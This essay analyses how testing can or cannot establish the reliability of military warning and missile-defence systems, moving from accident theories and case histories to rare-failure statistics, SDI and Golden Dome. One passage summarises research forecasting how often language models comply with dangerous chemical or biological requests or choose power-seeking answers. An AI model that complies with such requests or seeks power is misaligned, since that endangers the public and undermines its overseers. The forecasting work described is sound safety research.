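In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work under time pressure and very rarely failed. They chose an electricity grid, air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts describe what they saw on the carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987).

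A plane lands on a carrier by hooking a cable, and for each landing the crew must set four separate arresting-gear engines to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people may listen for errors as the settings are called out. By April 1987 the USS Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. Even the most junior sailor on deck can stop flight operations without asking permission, and won't be punished for being wrong.

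Members of the Berkeley group turned these observations into high-reliability theory, which holds that organisations can prevent serious accidents through constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of learning from mistakes. The theory is much less encouraging about testing before deployment. According to Rochlin and colleagues, when jets replaced propeller aircraft, crews could learn the new routines only at sea. When the Navy shortened one ship's preparation period by two weeks, the risks were visibly higher. The theory therefore predicts that tests ashore will miss a great deal that a good crew will later discover in use. Crews can learn this way on a ship that lands aircraft every day, but a missile-warning crew cannot, because it does not face repeated nuclear attacks.

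It would count against the theory if organisations with all these good habits still had serious accidents as often as others. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, raise the more basic objection that the Berkeley group studied the wrong systems. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart so that there is time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. These systems are loosely coupled, so Perrow would expect them to have good records. I find no good reply to this in the Berkeley study, which presents carriers as a challenge to Perrow's conclusion.

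### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, used the history of US nuclear forces to compare the two theories. There has never been an accidental nuclear war, which seems to favour the high-reliability school. Sagan looked instead at the near misses, including those of the Cuban missile crisis, to see whether the organisations had behaved as that school would expect.

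On 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force was using a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, to watch for missiles from Cuba. The operators were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. They mistook the combination for an attack and told NORAD to expect an impact near Tampa, Florida, within minutes. NORAD knew for certain that the report was false only when nothing exploded.

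Other radars should have contradicted the report, but they were not working. The office that normally told radar crews about passing satellites had been given other work because of the crisis. A tester could easily have run the tape during a satellite pass, but would have found it much harder to think of doing so with both safeguards missing, since the crisis had helped to remove them.

Sagan also found a safety measure that could have caused a false alarm. Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 bomber flying near the Thule radar so that, if contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether the Soviets had attacked it. In January 1968 the bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. There was no nuclear explosion, but if the bomber had hit the radar, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, as it would have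 expected in an attack.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. He added that the interests of groups within the military often kept them from learning from accidents. His evidence is impressive, but it doesn't settle the matter, because something stopped each near miss from becoming an accident, and a defender of high reliability can attribute that to the organisation just as Sagan can attribute it to luck.

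His findings suggest that a service that wants a new system will tend to play down bad test results. This claim would be weaker if there were many cases of services cancelling or delaying systems they wanted after poor tests.

### Leveson's criticism of both

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who would keep AI out of nuclear command, thinks Perrow is too pessimistic and the high-reliability school too simple. She, Dulac and their colleagues accept that extra safety devices can cause accidents. They cite a Michigan reactor where, in 1966, a piece of metal added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But they say Perrow was wrong to treat backups as the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove a hazardous material, simplify a design or loosen the coupling between its parts. They can limit the harm from accidents they didn't foresee, as a shipbuilder does by providing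 lifeboats without knowing what will sink the ship.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also accuse both schools of confusing reliability with safety. A reliable part always does what its specification requires, so if the specification is wrong, the part will do the wrong thing. The trade magazine Control quotes Leveson as saying that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed". She calls safety an emergent property, which engineers have to design into the whole system.

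NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is a well-known example of an accident in which the sensors and software both worked. The software probably registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still some 40 metres up. The requirements didn't state clearly enough that the software should ignore that jolt.

On this view, a developmental test will miss the worst problems because it compares the system with the same specification that contains the mistake. Testers would do better to work out beforehand which states of the whole system are dangerous and what could lead to them. Leveson's method for doing this is one of the search methods. It would be evidence against her view if systems designed this way had as many accidents as others. Finding a missing requirement after an accident is not enough to support her view, because with hindsight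 someone can always write one. For example, a rule about neighbouring radars would have prevented the Patriot's ghost tracks in 2003, but it's unclear whether anyone would have thought of it beforehand.

### Ding on how armed forces buy software

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, agrees with Leveson that the causes of accidents arise early, but he blames the buying process. In *Machine Failing* (October 2024), he argues that Perrow and the high-reliability school both concentrate on what happens after a system is fielded. US military software has usually followed a "waterfall" model, which moves from requirements to design, development and then testing. Users try the system near the end, when it is too late to change its basic design, as happened with the Patriot.

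Ding works out what each of the three theories predicts for each case, then compares the predictions with declassified documents, archived discussions among computer specialists, and interviews with people who built and tested the systems. One of his four cases is the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Operational testing had already shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for radar-seeking missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or told the operators about it in training.

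In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker would. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings and calculate the rate themselves. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. He recalls that the Navy's review of the software requirements amounted to one meeting of a few hours.

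There may also have been an interaction between ships. By one reconstruction, Aegis replaced the airliner's track number with one from another ship, the USS Sides, and then gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing far away. When the Vincennes crew asked about the old number, they would have received data on a descending plane. This looks very much like one of Perrow's accidents. Ding replies that the designers should have foreseen the danger of changing numbers automatically, or at least made the system alert the operator. Perrow and Ding can both be right, since an interaction can surprise the crew and still be one that a careful designer would have caught.

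His third case is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which hit an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The crew had become confused about which touch-screen station was controlling the propellers. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on designing equipment for people to use. When it surveyed crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

The contrasting case is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its software unit, which develops programs in short cycles and has users try each version. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team made several repairs within 12 hours, using comments from the flight planners.

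Ding shows convincingly that late testing can find a fault and still do no good. He is less convincing about how much the waterfall model raises the risk, because he chose three accidents in systems developed that way and one success in a system that was not. Perrow complained that investigators blame conditions they find after an accident without checking places that had the same conditions and no accident, and his complaint applies here too. Ding expects early trials with operators to find more hazards while there is still time to fix them. He would be wrong if software developed in short cycles had just as many accidents in comparable use. He also doubts that continuous releases without fixed requirements would suit nuclear command and control.

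### Applying the theories to AI

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues for applying Perrow's theory to AI. Machine-learning systems, he says, are complex in Perrow's sense because they are opaque, and many act too fast for a person to intervene. Software that monitors an AI system adds parts that can fail in their own ways, and may make operators trust the system too much. With some AI systems, nobody may recognise a near miss, so organisations lose the warnings they learn from.

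Maas thinks some AI systems are more exposed to accidents than others. Where officials have weeks to act on an output, they have time to notice a mistake. In hospitals and transport, everyone involved wants the system to be safe and has some reason to share lessons. Neither condition holds in war, so he expects military AI to be among the worst affected. He also predicts that tests in a simulated environment will not include every situation the system will meet in the world. If fast, interconnected AI systems were used competitively for a long time without cascading failures, that would be evidence against his view.

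Five years later, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, judged that AI was already complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. Their judgement about coupling is out of date now that the Pentagon has deployed tens of thousands of AI agents. Their evidence for complexity is also weaker than it looks, because they cite the 175 billion numerical settings in the language model GPT-3, while Perrow was concerned with interactions that operators cannot follow in time. In his terms, a huge model whose output an analyst reads the next day is much less dangerous than a small one connected directly to an alarm.

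Later writers still use "inevitable" loosely. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) says that putting powerful AI into critical infrastructure brings an "inevitable risk" of serious incidents. This is a much weaker claim than that accidents are inevitable. Even if accidents were inevitable, it would not follow that any particular fault was impossible to find by testing.

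Most of the remedies Maas suggests would move a system away from the combination of complexity and tight coupling that Perrow considers dangerous, by slowing it down, making it easier to understand or limiting what it may do outside its intended setting. He also suggests that organisations use several different AI designs, so that one error does not spread to all of them. The Pentagon, by contrast, is moving towards a single shared platform, Maven.

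## How much testing would it take to rule out a rare failure?

Elementary statistics gives a way to work out how long a test should run, which Perrow's theory does not. For rare failures, the test would usually have to run far longer than is practical.

### The 3/T rule

Suppose that a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures a year. The probability that it gets through T years without failing is

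e^(−λT).

If testers run it for T years and see no failure, they cannot conclude that λ is zero. But they can reject any rate that would have made such a clean run unlikely, which by convention means a probability below 5 per cent. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, so the highest rate still compatible with the test is about

3/T.

Suppose a warning system should give fewer than one false attack warning in 100 years. Setting 3/T equal to 1/100 gives T = 300 years of testing without a false warning. A system whose true rate is one in 1,000 years still has a 26 per cent chance of giving at least one false warning in that time, and one false warning raises the total testing required to about 474 years.

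One false attack warning in 100 years is also a lax target. A system with that rate has a 33 per cent chance of giving a false warning over a service life of 40 years. Showing that the chance is no more than 1 per cent would require about 12,000 years of testing without a false warning. These calculations first require a decision about how much risk is tolerable, and Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that governments have not yet made that decision for AI.

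Running a hundred simulations in parallel would cut the 300 years to three, but only if they reproduce the operational profile. Whether anyone can do this for a war is a separate problem. The simulations need different inputs, because a hundred copies with identical inputs provide no more evidence than one. The failure rate also has to stay constant over each system's running time. The Patriot's clock error grew with running time, so a hundred batteries, each restarted after an hour, would have accumulated 100 hours of testing without losing a target to it.

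Leveson objects that failure probabilities assume randomness, which software lacks. A program given the same input in the same state will do the same thing every time. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, agree that software is either correct or incorrect, but they say the randomness comes from the outside world, which supplies the inputs in an unpredictable order. This answer works well when the input is sunlight on clouds, but much less well when an opponent chooses the inputs on purpose.

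### Less than one failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation often requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. By the 3/T rule, demonstrating that would take three billion hours of testing, or about 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

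Testing would still take too long if engineers repaired faults as they found them, as they normally do. Butler and Finelli extrapolate from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98 per cent of its inputs with one fault removed and on fewer than one in 1,000 with six removed. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Having several teams write separate versions wouldn't shorten the testing much either, because testers would need about as long to show that the versions never fail together.

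Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found similar diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. At the 40th failure, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 units of running time. By the 130th, it was 1,054, so nearly twelve times as much testing had made it less than four times as long. Faults that frequently show up get removed early, leaving those that rarely do. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

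Systems that rarely receive an input are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers could demonstrate the same reliability in 1.3 years. A decision-support tool that a commander consults once a day has this input rate, but the calculation involves more than 400 million tests, and a person or a program has to judge whether each answer is right. If an analyst needed ten minutes per answer, checking them all would take about 8,000 years of continuous work.

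Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests feasible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but say that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the method of deciding which answers are correct. Requirements had also become stricter by then. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station was allowed to fail once in ten million demands, but that of a proposed new reactor only once in a billion.

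### The driverless-car calculation

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (again, 3 divided by the rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for that fleet.

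In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones (2025) calls the 400 years "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but a fleet of that size is already a deployment. A national warning system has no equivalent fleet, because only one copy of it exists.

A better way to reduce the miles needed is to count something more common than deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, proposes crashes, for which about a million miles would be enough. Thomas (2016), in a reply with the same title, adds that the cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers. For a warning system, this would mean counting small errors, such as when one sensor makes a false detection and the crew catches it. Road statistics show how many crashes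 there are for each death, but nobody knows how many false detections there would be for each mistaken launch. Counting small errors can therefore show whether a warning system is getting better or worse, but not how likely it is to cause a mistaken launch.

### What prior evidence adds

The calculations so far ignore any prior knowledge of the system. A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which states how likely various failure rates seem before the test, and updates it with the results. In the simplest case of Littlewood and Strigini's model, engineers who expect a median of b hours before the first failure, and then test for t hours without one, should expect a median of a further b + t hours before a failure. An engineer with no prior opinion therefore needs a billion hours of testing without a failure to reach a median of a billion hours. To reach a median of a million hours after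 testing for only a thousand, an engineer must already expect a median of 999,000 hours before the test.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, require less of the engineers. They only have to state a design goal ε, which is a failure rate well below the limit p, and their confidence θ that the system has met it. The calculation then makes the most pessimistic assumption consistent with those beliefs, which for a clean test is that if the system has missed its goal, its true rate lies only just above the limit. When the rates are small, the amount of failure-free testing needed for 95 per cent confidence is about

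n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

If engineers are 90 per cent confident that a driverless car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, they need 69 million clean miles to show that it is at least as safe, instead of 275 million. If they are only 10 per cent confident, they need 476 million. The formula gives these results for the warning system, with a limit of one false attack warning in 100 years and a design goal of one in 10,000:

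| Confidence before testing that the system meets its goal | Failure-free years needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 519 |
| 50% | 297 |
| 90% | 75 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows the method's weakness. Engineers who start out 95 per cent confident need no test at all, so the result depends entirely on how they came by that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A learned component by itself provides much less basis for confidence. A test run without failures, however long, also cannot support a claim of a failure rate lower than the original goal.

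After a system changes, much of the evidence from earlier tests no longer counts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the general rule that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that the testers ran. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles an updated version must drive if the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles. Engineers who are 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse need about 19 million more miles. Those who are 80 per cent sure need about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because they no longer have any direct evidence that the new version meets the design goal. The problem is worse for agentic systems because, as Richard and colleagues point out, an agent with a memory changes from one week to the next even if nobody updates it.

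Poor records can also produce false confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that fails once after a long run without failures. An assessor who knows only that it failed can regain confidence through further failure-free running. If the assessor also knows whether the failure was a false alarm or a missed danger, but has no separate evidence about how rare each kind can be, no amount of further running will restore confidence under the most pessimistic calculation, because in a good system that kind of failure might almost never happen. The assessor with less information therefore ends up more confident. The distinction matters for a nuclear warning system, where a false alarm might start a war and a missed attack might prevent any response.

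### Counting combinations

Running a system under typical conditions is a slow way to find an interaction that occurs only when several unusual conditions coincide. Testers can instead try combinations deliberately, but 50 components form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 groups of three and about 15.9 million groups of six. If each component has just two settings, the system has about 1.1 quadrillion configurations.

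Combinatorial testing exploits the fact that every test sets all the components at once, and so tries one combination for every pair. Three switches have eight configurations, but these four tests cover every pair of settings:

| Test | Switch A | Switch B | Switch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Nine well-chosen tests are enough to cover every combination of settings for any two of 50 switches. Doing the same for any six takes at least 64 tests, and in practice many more, but still a tiny fraction of the roughly one quadrillion tests needed to cover every combination of all 50.

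The method would miss a fault that occurs only when 20 particular settings are combined. In 2004, Richard Kuhn, a computer scientist at the US standards agency NIST, and his colleagues published encouraging evidence about how many factors it takes to trigger a fault. They studied reported faults in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database, and found that one or two factors were enough to trigger most of them and that none needed more than six. Their evidence has an obvious bias, because a fault that needs ten factors would seldom occur and might never be reported. Still, combinations of six factors are a sensible place for testers to stop. The findings also suggest that testing pairs alone is not enough, which fits Leveson's warning that engineers cannot understand closely coupled systems by examining interactions two at a time and adding up the results.

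The Moorestown false alarm of October 1962 required four conditions at once, one of which was that an office was too busy with other work to send its usual satellite notices. With 50 factors there are 230,300 groups of four. A good set of tests would have covered this one, but only if somebody had listed the office's workload as a factor, which was the difficult part.

The list is even harder to write for a learned component. Testers can vary cloud, sun angle and the age of the sensor, but an image classifier receives thousands or millions of pixel values and may respond to a pattern that nobody listed. Covering every pair of brightness levels for just two pixels with 256 levels each takes at least 65,536 images, nearly all of them meaningless. Few factors may have been enough in Kuhn's data because programmers write conditions that mention a few variables at a time. A neural network mixes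 its inputs in successive layers, so this explanation doesn't apply to it, and Kuhn's finding remains unproven for learned components.

Even tests that cover every combination cannot give a failure rate, because they deliberately ignore how often each combination occurs in service. They can find a fault that 300 years of ordinary running would miss, but they cannot replace that running as evidence that false warnings are rare.

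### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A test that records only passes and failures doesn't measure how likely a failure was. Suppose a language model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000. A single test of that request will almost always count as a pass, but the model will eventually comply if enough people ask. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the probability that each request will produce the bad behaviour, and studies how the highest probability in a set of requests grows as the set gets larger.

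To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose the worst of 100 sampled requests has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in sample size, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. This pattern means that −log(−log p), where p is the highest probability among n requests, rises in a straight line with log n. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in their sample and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for events such as record floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

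Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, generated up to 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tried them on several Claude models. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72 per cent were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. A simpler statistical method gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time. Their method also did well at predicting which instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers, though only on multiple-choice questions.

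This is real progress, because the method predicts failures that never occurred in the sample. If it could forecast from a sample to one 1,000 times as large for the invented warning system, about four months of testing could replace 300 years. However, Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to that scale, and their small and large samples came from the same source. They left to later work the problem of distribution shift, in which the data in service differ from the data in testing, as they would severely in a crisis.

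The method also needs a measure of how close the system came to failing. A missile classifier can supply one, such as the score it gives to sunlight on a cloud. But at NORAD in 1979, test data either crossed into the live display or did not, so the display would not have shown a gradual approach to a false attack.

### Does anyone need certainty?

A defender of testing can fairly object that the pessimistic results refute only the claim that testing can prove a system will never fail. Nobody should claim that, and no airliner comes with such a proof. Testing removes the most common failures first because they turn up soonest. In Butler and Finelli's example, the program's failure rate fell more than a thousandfold between the first repair and the sixth. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written at Britain's defence laboratory, argues that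 engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini also say they never set a numerical limit for all software. The reliability that testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

For most military equipment this reply is right. If a logistics program orders the wrong spare part once a year, the harm is small and somebody will report it. The reply is much weaker when some failures are far more harmful than others. Suppose a warning system has two faults. Twice a year it displays nonsense numbers, which officers dismiss within minutes. Once in 200 years it displays a convincing but false attack, and every command post sees the same picture. A one-year test has an 86 per cent chance of revealing the first fault and a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing the second. Repairing the first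 would remove more than 99 per cent of the system's failures but almost none of the danger. It might even increase the danger, because officers who never see a false alarm have less reason to doubt a convincing one.

Nobody has proved the existing warning systems safe either. Leveson credits conservative engineering for 50 years without a loss, but treated as a failure-free test, that record rules out only rates above about one loss in 17 years. Most of the confidence in the old systems therefore has to come from the engineering itself, which is a form of prior evidence. Replacing a simple part with a learned one gives up some of that evidence.

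Engineers can also require less of the software. Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods cannot support broad claims about how an agentic system will behave, but once mature could support narrower ones, such as claims about a mission with firm boundaries. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidance in which Britain's nuclear inspectors told the industry never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed greater reliability had to get it from something other than the software.

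## Can a system be tested if it will first be fully used in a war?

Statistical estimates of rare failures depend on testers being able to reproduce the conditions of service. Nobody can do that for a defence against a large nuclear attack. In the 1980s, American computer scientists argued over what this implied, after President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored ways of shooting down Soviet missiles with weapons on satellites and on the ground. The software for such a defence would have to recognise an attack, track each missile, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check which shots had hit.

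### Parnas's argument

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), David Parnas explained why he had resigned that June from the panel advising SDI's managers on this software. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and did not object to defence research as such.

Parnas argued that software that aims weapons has to contain assumptions about the targets, because these determine how often it samples the sensors and what it discards as noise. The Soviet Union could change its missiles and decoys, perhaps on the day of the attack, which would make some of these assumptions wrong. It could also jam or destroy parts of the defence, so nobody could know beforehand which satellites, links and computers would still be working. Parnas had seen software cope with failing parts only under four conditions, none of which would hold in a nuclear attack: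 engineers knew from experience which failures to expect, the failures were rare and independent, there was capacity to spare, and a late answer did no lasting harm.

Testing and repair normally make up for wrong assumptions. Even after a minor change to an aircraft's software, the armed forces tested it on the ground and then in flights that closely resembled combat. Faults still turned up in battle, and programmers repaired them on the spot. Parnas describes programmers flying by helicopter to Navy ships, and notes about faults written on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. But nobody could rehearse a Soviet nuclear attack realistically, and the war would be over too quickly for anyone to repair the software.

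Parnas also worried that engineers could not show the software would meet its deadlines, because the amount of computing would depend on the targets and they could not work out the worst case. Another worry was that the software would have to connect many sensors and weapons, each running complex software that its makers would keep changing independently.

Parnas concluded that nobody could ever be confident that the system would work, even if it happened to be correct. This is a version of the weak claim, since he did not say that tests would find nothing, but it is still damaging. Testers could find any number of faults and still have no good reason to rely on the system.

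### The reply: change the design

The panel continued without him, but the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concedes much of his case. The group agreed that the software would contain errors and that only a war could test the whole system. It also judged that the contractors' designs it had seen were not feasible, because they needed overly sophisticated software and nobody could test them adequately. The contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the command software as an accessory that would cost less than 5 per cent of the total.

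The group still thought that the software was achievable within several years if the designers made testing one of their main aims. It proposed dividing the defence into small battle groups of satellites. Each battle group would share detailed tracking data internally, perhaps every hundredth of a second, and send only a summary up the chain of command. If every battle group could fight alone, testers could test them one at a time and infer how the whole defence would perform. Less coordination would waste some shots, but in a preliminary analysis, satellites that chose their own targets needed only about 20 per cent more shots than perfectly coordinated ones.

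The group pointed out that the United States already relied on a system that hadn't been tested as a whole, its nuclear missile force. If one type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about the same proportion to hit in a war, because one missile's malfunction doesn't generally cause another's.

This inference depends on the assumption that the parts fail independently. Suppose a defence has 400 satellites, each with an 80 per cent chance of working in battle. If they fail independently, about 320 will work, and the number will almost certainly be between 290 and 350. Now add a 5 per cent chance that the enemy has a decoy that fools the software on all of them. The average falls only to 304, but in one war out of 20 there is no defence at all. The decoy is a common cause, a single condition that makes many parts fail together. Testing the satellites one at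 a time would reveal the problem only if the testers already had the decoy.

The Eastport group hoped that different manufacturers would make different mistakes. Using several manufacturers would help with programming errors, but much less with decoys if they all relied on the same intelligence about them. The group also wanted to keep some coordination, such as sharing out targets in mid-flight so that no single area on the ground faced too many warheads. It admitted that this coordination would be hard to test directly and that engineers would have to rely on simulation.

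### The verdict of 1988

Congress asked its research arm, the Office of Technology Assessment, to examine the dispute. Parnas and Charles Seitz, who had put the Eastport report together, both sat on the advisory panel for the office's report, *SDI* (1988). The office found a "significant probability", meaning one large enough to take seriously, that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real battle. It defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of performance. It also thought the system might not pass even the more realistic peacetime tests. The large systems that people trusted, such as the long-distance telephone network, had become dependable only after long use and many corrections.

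SDI's managers answered that adequate testing would be possible and that the armed forces had fielded other systems without testing them completely, such as the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis system. Minuteman supports their case only to the extent that the missiles are independent of one another. Aegis was an unfortunate example, because the crew of the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while using it two months after the report came out.

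The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged two points in the defence's favour. In the first version of the defence, the satellites carrying interceptors would be so far apart that they would seldom compete for the same target, so they would need little coordination. The office also observed that Soviet planners could not be certain the defence would fail, and this uncertainty might deter them from attacking. This deterrence argument is reasonable for a missile defence, but it does not apply to a warning system, where the danger is a false alarm on one's own side.

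The United States never deployed the SDI defence, so the argument was never settled in practice. Some of Parnas's premises have weakened since. Computers are much faster, so deadlines and unpredictable loads are a smaller problem. He wrote that mathematical proof was far from handling even small software systems, but engineers have since proved an entire operating-system kernel correct. However, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which could itself contain wrong guesses about enemy decoys. AI models can now write a fix in minutes, so repairing software during a battle is no longer absurd, though nobody would have time to test the fix properly.

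His premises about the enemy still hold, because an opponent can hide what he will do and attack the defence itself. Makers also still change their parts independently. Whether a realistic rehearsal is possible depends on the size of the attack, since nobody can stage a launch of a thousand missiles but a test range might be able to launch a handful.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered Golden Dome, a missile defence meant to protect against missile attacks of every kind, including those from major powers. In September 2026 the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, set a narrower priority, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing equipment to defend against rogue states and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders.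 The second, due by 2035, is supposed to add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons. Realistic tests of the first stage are more plausible than they were for SDI because it is meant to stop smaller attacks.

Guetlein has called the command-and-control design the programme's "secret sauce", and a consortium of nine companies is guiding its development. The Pentagon has not published the design. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in it. Even if that AI controlled only interceptors, it would be nuclear-adjacent, because the attack they were meant to stop would also force the president to consider retaliation.

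Testing has begun with this software. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the programme has held two large tests, one in June at White Sands in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the vice director, said they were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, over the longest ranges yet. Separately, 12 contractors passed ground tests of parts for space-based interceptors. To pass the flight tests, which begin in 2027, a contractor must launch an interceptor to a designated place in space, which is much easier than hitting a missile designed to get past defences.

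Gibson promised "bigger and more complex" tests over the next year if Congress provides the money. In November his colleague Marcia Holmes said that work was continuing on funds already committed, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Lieutenant General Collins, director of the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress in a written statement that the agency is responsible for engineering, integrating and testing the whole system.

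Satellites that are likely to be central to Golden Dome are behind schedule. The Space Development Agency is building them to detect and track missiles, and GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) says the agency should be more realistic about its risks. Briseño's *Missile Detection System Readiness Miscalculated, GAO Says* (2026) reports that the agency overestimated how ready its technology was. According to Space4Peace's *GAO flags risks in Space Development Agency's missile-tracking satellite program*, it also underestimated the work on the ground systems and later added integration and software tasks to the contract. A full test of the command software would have to wait for the satellites or use simulated data in their place.

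Much of the public criticism is about cost and basic effectiveness. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system meeting the original order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while Guetlein puts his own design at $185 billion over ten years. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026) argues that the United States has spent over $450 billion on missile defence since the 1960s without demonstrating a reliable defence against intercontinental missiles. Shephard Media's *Golden Dome for America hits one-year mark but key questions remain* reports that the rules and authorities for operating the system are still unclear, which is more directly relevant to testing. An end-to-end test has to include the person who authorises an interception, so testers cannot run one until that authority is assigned.

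Gibson's defence of the design resembles the Eastport group's. He says it rests on "disaggregation", which spreads functions over many separate units. But the Eastport group wanted units that could fight independently, and a system can spread its functions over many units that cannot. Suppose there are ten sensors and ten weapons. If each sensor directs one weapon, there are ten chains to test. If any sensor can direct any weapon, there are 100, and one piece of software has to choose among them. The second arrangement copes better with the loss of a sensor, but it gives up much of the independence that would let testers infer the behaviour of the whole from its parts. Until the Pentagon publishes more, outsiders cannot tell which arrangement Golden Dome is closer to.

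### What each kind of test can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ground test of parts | Each part meets its specification | How the parts behave together, and whether the specification is right |
| Flight test | An interceptor can hit a real object in flight | How it would do against many objects, or ones that the testers did not choose |
| Exercise | Crews, procedures and equipment can work together | How people act when they believe that the attack is real |
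| Simulation | How the modelled system responds to thousands of different attacks | Whether the model matches the world |

Flight tests have the advantage of using real physics, but they are few and small. Safeguard, an American missile defence system of the 1970s, was tested against one or two missiles at a time, fired towards a test version in the Pacific. Having few tests also leaves the success rate uncertain. If a system scores 16 hits in 20 tests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate is 56 to 94 per cent.

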